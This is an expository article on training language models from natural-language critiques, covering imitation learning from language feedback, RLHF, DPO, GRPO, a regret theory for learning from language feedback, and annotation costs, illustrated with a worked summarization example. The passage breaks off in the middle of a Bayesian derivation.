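# Training language models with natural-language critiques: refinement, expert iteration and the comparison with reward-based fine-tuning

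## What language feedback is, and the training methods it competes with

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of existing text. They then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who ask, a stage called post-training. Post-training has mostly used worked examples for the model to copy and grades or votes for its own attempts. A human editor would more often write a comment, such as "the main point is missing" or "that figure is wrong". Language feedback is this kind of comment on a model's output, and researchers have developed several ways to train on it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) argued that a vote between two outputs conveys only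 limited information about what people want, and they trained a model on answers rewritten in response to written criticism.

### The model as a policy, and how training changes it

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do. For a language model the choice is an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, accordingly write the policy $\pi$ as a map from prompts to probability distributions over answers. The model produces its answer token by token, so

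$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every training method moves probability from some answers to others. The methods differ in where they get the information about which answers to favour.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to raise $\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, the log-probability of a good answer $y^*$ given a prompt $x$. These target answers are often demonstrations, meaning answers written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations from hired labellers as the first step towards InstructGPT. The formula does not depend on where the target came from, so a corrected draft can replace an answer that a person wrote from scratch.

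Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs only judgements of answers that a model has already produced. Labellers see two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number $r(x,y)$ that predicts the votes. The usual assumption, which *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

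$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards predict an even split, and a lead of 2 predicts that about 88% of votes go to the answer with the higher reward. In the last step the policy trains to earn high reward while staying near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the supervised fine-tuned model:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

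The subtracted term is the KL penalty. KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$, measures how far the distribution $p$ is from $q$. It is zero when they are identical and grows as $p$ puts weight where $q$ puts little. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the reference policy as a strong baseline that encodes prior knowledge and safe behaviour, and says the penalty controls how large a change the votes can cause. The InstructGPT team applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimization, in which the reward model's score still rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

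This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, which multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible for real models, so developers approximate the solution with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead solves the formula for the reward, which gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so the votes can train the policy directly, with no separate reward model.

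In mathematics and programming a piece of software can often do the judging, by comparing the final answer with a known result or by running tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is typically sparse, as *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) notes: it arrives at the end of the answer, often as a single bit for correct or incorrect. A common algorithm for this setting is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use its plainest form,

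$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,$$

where $A_i$, the advantage, decides how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of answer $i$. If two answers out of eight pass the tests, each of the two gets 0.75 and each of the other six gets −0.25. The same number applies to every token in an answer, including tokens that had no bearing on the result. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update at all.

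GRPO uses the group average in place of an additional network, typically as large as the policy, that would otherwise estimate the expected reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this substitution as GRPO's distinguishing feature. Reinforcement learning researchers call the replaced network a "critic", though it outputs numbers rather than written comments.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that a reward model ranks highest, without changing any weights. Scheurer and colleagues used it, with N = 64, as their baseline for learning from votes because it is often competitive with RLHF, although it takes more computation per answer. The selection shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of $\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$, or 3.17 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for N = 64. Fine-tuning the model on the selected answers builds a similar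 shift into its weights. Repeating the cycle of sampling, selection and fine-tuning is one form of expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate the output of a slower and stronger procedure.

Developers usually combine these methods. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats instruction tuning, reward modelling, reinforcement learning and direct preference methods as parts of a single recipe. The part that raises the probability of answers with a high scalar reward can be called reward-based fine-tuning, whether the reward comes from a reward model or an automatic checker.

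### A definition and an example

Language feedback, or a critique, is free text in which a critic says what is right or wrong with a particular answer and sometimes how to fix it. The critic may be a person, a model or a software tool. Song and colleagues write a critic as a distribution over comments, $c\sim\mathcal{M}(\cdot\mid x,y)$, which depends on both the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$.

Scheurer and colleagues gathered several kinds of judgement on the same Reddit posts. For each post an annotator voted between two summaries, criticised a third and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The criticism had to address the single most important shortcoming, which might concern coverage, accuracy, coherence or something else. An invented post of the same type shows how much information each kind of judgement carries:

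*Post:* "My sister is moving house and has asked me to keep her dog for a week. I said yes, but my lease forbids pets. How do I tell her?"

*Summary:* "My sister is moving house and wants me to keep her dog for a month."

The summary has two faults. It omits the lease, which is the reason for the post, and it turns a week into a month.

| Signal | What the judge supplies | What a learner can infer |
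|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 out of 10 | The summary is poor, for unknown reasons |
| Comparison | Worse than "My sister wants me to keep her dog, but my lease forbids pets." | The rival is better; the lease, the month or mere brevity may have decided the vote |
| Critique | "It leaves out that the lease forbids pets, which is the writer's whole problem." | Which omission matters most and roughly how to repair it; nothing about the month |
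| Demonstration | "I promised to keep my sister's dog for a week, but my lease forbids pets. How do I tell her?" | One good summary in full; the faults of the old one emerge only by comparing the two |

Because the critic mentions only the worst fault, a model that follows the comment exactly may add the lease but leave the month uncorrected. Votes carry little information, and annotators don't always agree on them. In the study by Scheurer and colleagues, annotators agreed with each other 70% of the time on selected comparisons. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, cites a finding that labellers take about three times as long to write a comment as to cast a vote. Song and colleagues describe text feedback as richer than a scalar reward and cheaper than a complete demonstration.

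### Where the boundaries lie

An instruction comes before the answer and does not depend on it. "Mention any obstacle the writer faces" is an instruction when it appears in the prompt, but a critique when given in reply to the dog summary. In *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated tasks for testing agents that learn from comments, the agent receives an instruction at the start of an episode and feedback only after it has acted.

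Authors use the word "explanation" differently. For Scheurer and colleagues, an explanation gives the reason why a labelled output is correct, while feedback describes how to improve a candidate. A comment on a good summary such as "The lease belongs here because the question depends on it" would be an explanation in this sense. Cheng and colleagues count explanation as a type of feedback, alongside reports of current performance and suggestions for the future. They mean an account of why some past behaviour was bad, which is a critique under the definition above.

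A stricter definition that required advice on how to fix the answer would exclude much of what people write. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) reports on 104 teacher-learner pairs who played ten games each. Evaluative messages, which grade the learner's behaviour, appeared in 63% of episodes. Descriptive messages, about desirable features, appeared in 34%, and imperative messages, which give the learner a course of action, in only 6%. The last figure is low partly because an ideal path was hard to describe in words in this game. Still, evaluation without advice is common enough that whether it counts as language feedback matters in practice.

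The single word "wrong" falls below that boundary because, although it is phrased as a comment, it conveys only a binary score. Cheng and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case of their setting, with the feedback template "You've received a reward of X." The comment "wrong about the lease" is above the boundary because it locates the fault.

A compiler error counts as language feedback, even though it is generated automatically. Hübotter and colleagues give a similar example, a runtime error from a coding environment that reports a division by zero, the line where it occurred and the input that triggered it. The text depends on the program and points to a place in it. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise groups compiler messages with model-written critiques as textual feedback. However, an error message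 describes a symptom, and the cause may be many lines earlier. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues warn in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that a model can receive accurate tool output and still misidentify the root cause.

A critique that contains the full solution is also a demonstration, so experiments that use such critiques need careful reading. The prompt template of Hübotter and colleagues inserts a correct solution if the model has found one in another attempt at the same question, and otherwise uses the error output. In one set of their experiments, the environment returns only a score, and successful attempts serve as the "feedback" on failed ones. Gains in these experiments show the value of placing a worked solution in the context but provide no evidence about criticism, because the context contains none.

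A rubric with marks has two parts. The criteria are written before the answer and work as an instruction, while the marks are several scores instead of one. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, gives the example of a summary of a passage on artificial intelligence that receives 1 for fluency, 0.7 for relevance and, separately, the comment "Misses the ethical concerns." The marks point to relevance as the weakness, but only the comment identifies what is missing. The survey also describes Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme in which professional translators tag each faulty span of a translation with an error type and a severity. These tags locate faults as precisely as any critique but use a fixed vocabulary instead of free text, so they could reasonably be classed as either scores or language feedback.

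### Two senses of "language-space policy"

Researchers use "language-space policy" to mean two different things. One is a policy whose actions are texts. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) train a network that receives a robot's camera image and the task and outputs a sentence at every planning step. A separate, frozen network converts the sentence and the robot's observations into arm movements. The sentence-writing network has ordinary numerical weights, which the team trained by expert iteration, trying variants of its sentences on the robot and fine-tuning on those that most improved the success rate. They call the result a language feedback policy, though its sentences direct the next movement and so are closer to instructions than to critiques.

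The other object is a policy that is itself a text. In Yao, Da and colleagues (2026), in *LangMARL*, each of several cooperating agents has a written policy made up of instructions, rules or examples, and a fixed model chooses the action after reading it:

$$a_t=\mathrm{LLM}\big(\pi^{\text{text}},\,s_t^{\text{text}}\big),$$

where $s_t^{\text{text}}$ describes the situation in words. After an episode a model writes a critique of each agent's contribution to the outcome. Further model calls turn the critiques into proposed edits, merge them and rewrite the policy text. In the dog example, a summarising model is a language-space policy in the sense of Jeong and colleagues, since it outputs text. The prompt that tells it how to summarise is one in the sense of Yao and colleagues.

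### Feedback for one answer and feedback that lasts

A model can use a critique without learning from it. If a user pastes the comment about the lease below the flawed summary and asks for another attempt, a capable model will add the lease. But its weights don't change, so the correction doesn't carry over to a new conversation about another post. For Tayal and colleagues, the key distinction is whether the effect of feedback persists, which they illustrate with a coding agent. When the agent reads test failures and revises its patch, the feedback affects only that episode. If developers later fine-tune the agent on its successful and failed attempts, the same material affects every future task.

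Song and colleagues express the difference as two objectives. A multi-turn objective adds up the rewards of all the answers in an exchange, including those that follow a critique. The single-turn objective,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big],$$

counts only a first attempt, with no critique in view. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning on the multi-turn objective improved the second answer and yielded little gain on the first. The distinction matters less for code, where an agent can often run the tests itself while it works. With human comments it matters a great deal, because most users want a good answer at once and no critic is at hand.

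Corrections can have a lasting effect without changing a model's weights. *NLPG* (2026) describes an agent whose model and program stay fixed while corrections accumulate in a policy memory. The method weighs each correction partly by the share of runs that support it, so that an accident in one run does not become a rule.

Five routes lead from a critique to a lasting change. Applied to the comment about the lease, they work as follows:

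- A model rewrites the summary with the comment in view, and supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to produce the rewritten version from the post alone. Scheurer and colleagues call this imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).
- Developers train the model on summaries paired with the comments they received. A user can later ask for a summary that would draw praise. Such a model is a feedback-conditional policy.
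- The model with the comment in its context acts as teacher, and training brings the same model without the comment into line with it. This is self-distillation, the approach of Hübotter and colleagues.
- A procedure converts the comment into rewards. *Text2Grad* (2025) matches the clauses of a critique to the spans of the answer they concern, gives each span its own reward and trains with a variant of PPO.
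- A person or a model adds a line to the prompt, such as "State whatever obstacle makes the writer ask", and leaves the weights alone.

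## Why a critique might teach more than a score

Developers who take any of these routes are betting that a model gains more from the comment about the lease than from a low mark. The argument for the bet has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. The critique carries more information about what the person wants than a number would. A vague comment ("could be better") doesn't, and neither does one that merely repeats the instruction.
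2. The model can decode the critique, that is, work out which change the words call for. It may lack the knowledge, or the words may be ambiguous: "tighten the ending" could mean shorten it or make its reasoning stricter.
3. The training update preserves the information. If developers convert the comment into a grade, or if the model's rewrite ignores it, the weights never receive what the critic wrote.
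4. The critique is correct. If the lease in fact allowed pets, a model that followed the comment would learn to state a falsehood.

### Sixteen requirements, one of them broken

Suppose a summary must meet 16 requirements and a draft breaks exactly one, with all 16 equally likely. The learner is given the list but not told which requirement the draft breaks. This leaves $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

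Suppose a draft breaks one of 16 requirements, each equally likely to be the broken one. A critic who names it gives the learner 4 bits of information at once. A judge who only passes or fails whole drafts gives at most 1 bit per verdict, so the learner needs at least four tries on average to find the fault. It can find it in four by reworking the draft so that it certainly meets eight of the requirements, using the verdict to tell whether the fault was among those eight, and continuing to halve the remaining possibilities. A learner that can test only one requirement at a time needs 8.4 tries on average and may need 15. Its first verdict gives only 0.34 bits on average, because it already expected to fail.

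A finer score may not help locate a fault. If a draft breaks one of 16 requirements, a judge who awards one point per requirement will give it 15 whichever one it breaks, so the score doesn't show where the fault is. If each requirement had a different, known weight, the total would identify the fault as exactly as a written critique could, but judges seldom score this way.

A longer comment also doesn't necessarily teach more. Fifty words of criticism contain far more than 4 bits as text, but most of those bits concern phrasing. If $G$ is the broken requirement and $C$ the critique, the information that $C$ gives about $G$ cannot exceed the original uncertainty about $G$: $I(G;C)\le H(G)=4$ bits. Extra text can even do harm. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of one annotator's past votes and had them predict that person's votes on new items. Adding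 a log of the annotator's clicks and viewing times lowered average accuracy from 48.9% to 45.7% on judgements of harmlessness and from 50.1% to 49.2% on helpfulness. Adding the annotator's spoken reasons instead raised it to 50.5% on harmlessness and 53.7% on helpfulness.

The example understates the advantage of critiques in one respect, because the learner already has the list. A critique can introduce a requirement that the learner had never considered. With verdicts alone, the learner would have to meet that requirement by accident before it saw a pass. Song and colleagues analyse this difficulty for sparse rewards.

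### Nobody can tell from a vote why an answer won

Scheurer and colleagues argue that preferences can be ambiguous. Suppose an agent runs to the right and reaches a goal, and a person prefers this attempt to another. The preference doesn't show whether the person liked the agent reaching the goal or running to the right. If the goal is then moved to the left, an agent that learned the wrong interpretation will run away from it. The person could have resolved the ambiguity by explaining the preference in one sentence.

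Pairs of ordinary answers are usually worse than this, because they differ in many ways. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that one of two sampled answers is rarely better in every respect. The paper's annotators agreed only moderately in their votes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement).

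However, combining many votes can resolve the ambiguity in a single vote. If short summaries win some comparisons and lose others, while summaries that mention the writer's obstacle consistently win, a reward model can learn that the obstacle matters and brevity doesn't. This works only if the two features vary independently in the data. If nearly all the summaries that mention the obstacle are also long, more votes on similar summaries won't separate the effects of the two features. A critique avoids this problem for the answer it addresses, but it remains unclear whether the comment about the lease applies to leases, to obstacles in general, or only to this post.

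### A theory of learning when the reward is hidden

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, turn the informal argument into mathematics. In each round $t$ an agent chooses an action $A_t$ from a finite set and receives a text $O_t$ about it. The action also earns a reward $r^*(A_t)$ between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. Its regret is the total reward it missed:

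$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\max_a r^*(a)-\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(A_t)\big]\Big).$$

The agent entertains a set $\mathcal{H}$ of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $\eta$ is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward $r_\eta(a)$ of every action and the distribution $f_\eta(a)$ of comments on it. For a film recommender, $\eta$ might describe a user's tastes. The set must contain the true hypothesis, and three assumptions link the comments to the reward:

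- Given a hypothesis, the agent can work out the reward of each action.
- The agent has a verifier, a loss $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ between 0 and 1 that is zero when comment $o$ on action $a$ is consistent with $\eta$ and positive when the two conflict.
- The feedback is unbiased: averaged over the comments that a hypothesis would generate, no other hypothesis has a lower loss than that hypothesis itself.

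The agent does not need to know how the critic chooses its words, because the verifier only has to rule out hypotheses that conflict with the feedback. If the agent bets on heads in a coin-tossing game and reads "match", the verifier can reject the hypothesis that the coin never lands heads, but cannot choose among the others. A comment that the coin seems to favour tails would let it reject more hypotheses.

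The difficulty of a task depends on how far comments on past actions settle the rewards of new ones. An action $a$ is $\epsilon$-transfer dependent on earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if, for every pair of hypotheses $\eta,\eta'$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i,O,\eta)\big]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2\;\Longrightarrow\;|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon.$$

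Here $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis achieves on comments generated by $\eta'$. An action $a$ depends on earlier actions if any two hypotheses that the earlier comments cannot separate assign $a$ nearly the same reward. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which none depends on its predecessors. It bounds how often an action's reward can still surprise the agent. The eluder dimension that Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 applies the same idea to an agent that sees rewards.

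Xu and colleagues work out the dimension for a puzzle in which the agent must find a hidden chain of $L$ reasoning steps, each chosen from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible steps. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last column shows the result for 4 steps with 10 options each, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | 4 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
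| Whether the whole chain is correct | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^{L}$ | 10,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ | 40 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 4 |
| The full correct chain | 1 | 1 |

Locating the error removes the exponential growth in the number of attempts. However, the size of the gap is due as much to the all-or-nothing reward as to language. If the reward counted the correct steps, the agent could change one step at a time and see how the count changed. This would take on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|L$ attempts, the same as being told where the first error is.

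A more general result covers "discriminative" feedback, where the verifier can use the comments to distinguish any two hypotheses that differ in reward. For such feedback, the transfer eluder dimension, with the loss suitably rescaled, is no larger than the eluder dimension for learning from rewards. By this measure, comments that contain at least the reward's information therefore make the problem no harder. The result does not cover random text, whose transfer eluder dimension is infinite.

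The team's algorithm, HELiX, learns by elimination. In each round it discards hypotheses that fit the accumulated comments noticeably worse than the best one does. If some action is optimal under all the survivors, it takes that action. Otherwise it acts on whichever surviving hypothesis promises the highest reward, so that it either collects the reward or learns something from the comment. Under the three assumptions its regret is at most of order

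$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{\dim_{TE}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ counts the hypotheses after grouping those that the verifier hardly distinguishes. Since this grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round tends to zero: 16 times as many rounds roughly halve the bound on it. A verifier with a squared-error loss improves the rate to $\sqrt{T}$.

To try the idea in practice, the team prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write several hypotheses, propose an action for each and score every action under every hypothesis. In Battleship and Minesweeper, this earned more reward than having the model write one hypothesis and act on it. Both agents read the same comments, so the experiment tests a way of using language feedback, not whether such feedback is better than rewards. The dimension also measures difficulty imperfectly. If the feedback reveals the best action but nothing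 else about the rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the task is trivial.

### When the model misreads the comment

The theory allows for a verifier that occasionally misreads comments, provided the errors don't favour a false hypothesis on average. If systematic misreading raises the true hypothesis's expected loss by up to $\Delta$ above the minimum, the regret bound gains a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per round, which doesn't shrink over time. An error of size $\delta$ in judging rewards adds only a term of order $\delta$ per round. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 adds 0.1 per round to the bound when the verifier misreads comments, but 0.01 when it misjudges rewards. These are upper bounds, so the actual regret may be smaller.

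A bad comment can do more damage than a bad verdict, as the example of the 16 requirements shows. Suppose a critic names the wrong requirement one time in five, choosing at random among the other 15. A learner that allows for this still gets about 2.5 bits from each critique, compared with at most 0.28 bits from a verdict with the same error rate. But a learner that believes every comment will rule out the real fault one time in five and repair something that wasn't broken. One mistaken vote among thousands barely changes a reward model, and independent mistakes tend to cancel, whereas a model learning from critiques will be misled every time it sees a phrase it always misreads in the same way.

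### What survives training

HELiX keeps every comment available and never changes the model's weights, so its guarantee does not show whether a training update preserves a critique. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of the feedback text they keep. Feedback-conditioned models train on the whole critique. Other methods use judgements to filter the model's own answers, or reduce the judgements to a score for each reasoning step. Preference methods keep one comparison per pair of answers. ILF keeps only the critique's effect on the rewritten answer.

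When a critique is converted to a score, later training cannot recover the information that was lost. If developers reduce a critique that names one of 16 requirements to "fail", at most 1 of its 4 bits of information remains. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that this loss happens routinely with reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a grade, because developers usually discard the reasoning and train on the grade.

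Reducing a critique to scores need not destroy what makes it useful. Tayal and colleagues report that scores for individual steps substantially outperform a score for the final outcome, though neither contains any words. Much of a critique's value comes from locating the error, as in the puzzle above. Tayal and colleagues suggest using rate-distortion theory, which describes how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy, to determine when a scalar is good enough. They also write that the field lacks formal guarantees about when verbal feedback reduces the number of samples needed. This is fair for methods that train weights, but it overlooks the theorem of Xu and colleagues.

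### The price of a critique and the price of a vote

The strongest practical argument for votes is that people can cast them quickly and developers can pool them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, each comparison took an annotator between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. A reward model trained on such votes can then grade new answers indefinitely. If 10,000 votes cost $4,000 and the resulting model grades ten million answers, the human labour comes to $0.0004 per answer. In ILF, by contrast, each answer to be improved needs its own critique.

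Pooling has limits, though. In the Skywork project, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small, carefully labelled set yielded almost no gain. Over-optimization is another limit. Ye and Benton (2026) found in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* that reward models trained only on an expert's scores were much less robust to over-optimization than those trained on the expert's full written feedback.

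Estimates of how much longer a critique takes than a vote vary widely. The survey figure of three times as long falls between two recent measurements. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators read a source document and two long answers. Voting alone took 419 seconds per pair. When annotators also highlighted good and bad passages and ticked reasons from a list, with optional comments, each pair took 455 seconds, or 9% more. He and colleagues had annotators watch a replay of their own session and explain their votes aloud, which took about five times as long per item as collecting the data logged during voting. The difference is plausible because someone who has just read two long answers closely already knows what is wrong with them, while a separate explanation session is new work.

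In CH-Wang's experiment, marking the faults in responses led to a better model than voting between responses. The team trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 277 voted pairs and others on pairs in which the model had rewritten the passages annotators disliked. Human judges gave the vote-trained model an Elo rating of 1465 and the best rewrite-trained model 1634. The size of the gap is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 points, and 277 votes are far too few to show what pooling many votes can achieve. The team also calculates that its protocol is over nine times faster per training pair, because each highlighted fault produces a pair. It cautions against judging the methods by the number of pairs alone, and its results support this, since cutting the 1,303 rewrite pairs to 277 lowered the rating only to 1620.

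The gains in He and colleagues' study were smaller, and the price was much higher. Adding spoken reasons to the votes raised accuracy by 1.6 and 3.6 percentage points. Averaged over all conditions, the system did not significantly beat a rule that always guessed the annotator's most frequent vote. But doubling the number of examples from four to eight added at most 0.3 points, so a few more votes in the prompt would not have replaced the reasons.

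Critiques cost very little when a model writes them. *Text2Grad* puts its annotation cost, with GPT-4o as the critic, on the order of $0.001 per training sample, at least a hundred times less than a human vote in the Skywork project. Model-written votes are cheap too, so the saving comes from replacing the human annotator and isn't a reason to prefer critiques to votes. When a model does the judging, the choice between them depends less on labelling cost than on how often the model's comments are right.

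## Refining an answer with a critique, then imitating the refinement

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) ends in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes it the simplest way to train a model with critiques. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the procedure and tested it with 100 critiques. Scheurer and colleagues (2023) named it, gave a derivation for it and repeated the experiment with 5,000 critiques. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied it to programming, and *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) gave a single derivation covering both programming and the earlier application.

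### The algorithm on the dog summary

One round of ILF has five steps:

1. A model drafts a summary of the post: "My sister is moving house and wants me to keep her dog for a month."
2. A person comments that the draft leaves out the lease, which forbids pets.
3. A refinement model reads the post, the draft and the comment, and writes several new summaries. The 2023 study sampled five per post.
4. A model answers a yes/no question about each new summary: does it incorporate the comment? The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Because the answer varies with the wording of the question, the team averaged the scores over five wordings.
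5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy on the post paired with the highest-scoring summary. The draft and the comment don't appear in the training example, so the policy has to learn to mention the lease from the post alone.

Suppose the refinement model wrote these three summaries (the texts and scores are invented):

| Refinement | Score |
|---|---|
| "My sister wants me to keep her dog for a month, but my lease forbids pets." | 0.9 |
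| "My sister is moving and wants me to keep her dog, but there is a problem with my lease." | 0.7 |
| "My sister is moving and needs me to take her dog, and I don't know what to tell her." | 0.4 |

The first refinement is selected, although it still wrongly says a month instead of a week. The yes/no question is about the comment, which didn't mention the month, so fine-tuning will reinforce this error along with the mention of the lease. This should be fairly rare in the 2023 data, because the annotators reported that their comment covered every important shortcoming for 92% of the training summaries.

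In the summarization experiments, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, text-davinci-001, wrote the drafts, refined them and scored the refinements. OpenAI's interface did not allow customers to fine-tune that model, so the researchers fine-tuned the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 instead. The fine-tuned model therefore learned from corrections of another model's mistakes, which matters when interpreting the results below.

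### The objective behind the algorithm

Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF from a target distribution in which better answers are more probable:

$$p^*_x(y)\propto\exp\big(\beta R(x,y)\big).$$

$R(x,y)$ is the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the target favours quality. (In the RLHF formula $\beta$ divides the reward, so a large $\beta$ has the opposite effect there.) The policy should come as close to the target as possible, which means minimizing

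$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_x\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\text{constant}-\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p^*_x(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The constant doesn't depend on the weights $\theta$. What remains is supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from $p^*_x$.

Nobody can draw answers from $p^*_x$ directly, since that would require scoring every possible text. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing from a more convenient distribution $q_x$, the proposal, and reweighting the results:

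$$\sum_y p^*_x(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y q_x(y)\,\frac{p^*_x(y)}{q_x(y)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The closer the proposal is to the target, the fewer samples the estimate needs. Critiques come in here. ILF uses the whole refinement procedure as its proposal, with a draft $y_0$, a critique $c$ from the critic $\mathcal{M}$ and a refinement $y_1$ from the refinement model $\pi_\psi$:

$$q_x(y_1)=\sum_{y_0,\,c}\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\;\mathcal{M}(c\mid x,y_0)\;\pi_\psi(y_1\mid x,y_0,c).$$

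A refinement $y_1^i$ with score $R_i$ should then receive the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\beta R_i)/q_x(y_1^i)}{\sum_j\exp(\beta R_j)/q_x(y_1^j)}.$$

The numerator contains $q_x(y_1^i)$, which can't be computed because it sums over every draft the model might have written and every comment a person might have made. The team therefore assumes that $q_x$ is the same for all the sampled refinements, so it cancels and the weights depend only on the scores. The last column of the next table is calculated without this assumption, for a case where the refinement procedure was ten times as likely to produce the first summary as either of the others.

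| Score | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=10$ | $\beta\to\infty$ | $\beta=10$, first summary ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |

As $\beta\to\infty$, all the weight goes to the best-scoring refinement. ILF uses this limit, so its objective is to maximize $\log\pi_\theta(y_1^{\text{best}}\mid x)$, with one target per prompt.

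The constancy assumption is very strong. The team justifies it by the high quality of human feedback, which makes all the refinements about equally good, but equally good summaries can have very different probabilities. If a model gives each token of one 30-token summary a probability 8% higher than the corresponding token of another, it is ten times as likely to write the first. A tenfold difference is enough to change which summary gets the most weight at $\beta=10$.

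As $\beta \to \infty$, the highest-scoring refinement is chosen whether or not $q_x$ is constant, because $\exp(\beta R_i)$ eventually outgrows any fixed ratio of probabilities. But the choice is still limited to refinements sampled from the proposal. With five samples per post, the policy learns the best of five attempts by a particular refinement model, which may be far from the best summary under the target distribution. The limit also weakens one of the advantages the team claims over reinforcement learning, that ILF teaches a diverse set of good answers. With only one target kept per prompt, any diversity has to come from random sampling and differences between prompts.

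The method also substitutes a yes/no question about whether a summary incorporates a comment for the measure of quality that the derivation requires. Scheurer and colleagues argue that quality doesn't depend on the draft or the comment but is easier to judge with both in view. The dog summary shows how the answer to the yes/no question can differ from the summary's quality.

### The Bayesian reading

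An appendix to the 2023 paper reaches the same algorithm by another path. It treats "this answer is good" as an observation and asks how a model should update on it. For any distribution $q$ over answers,

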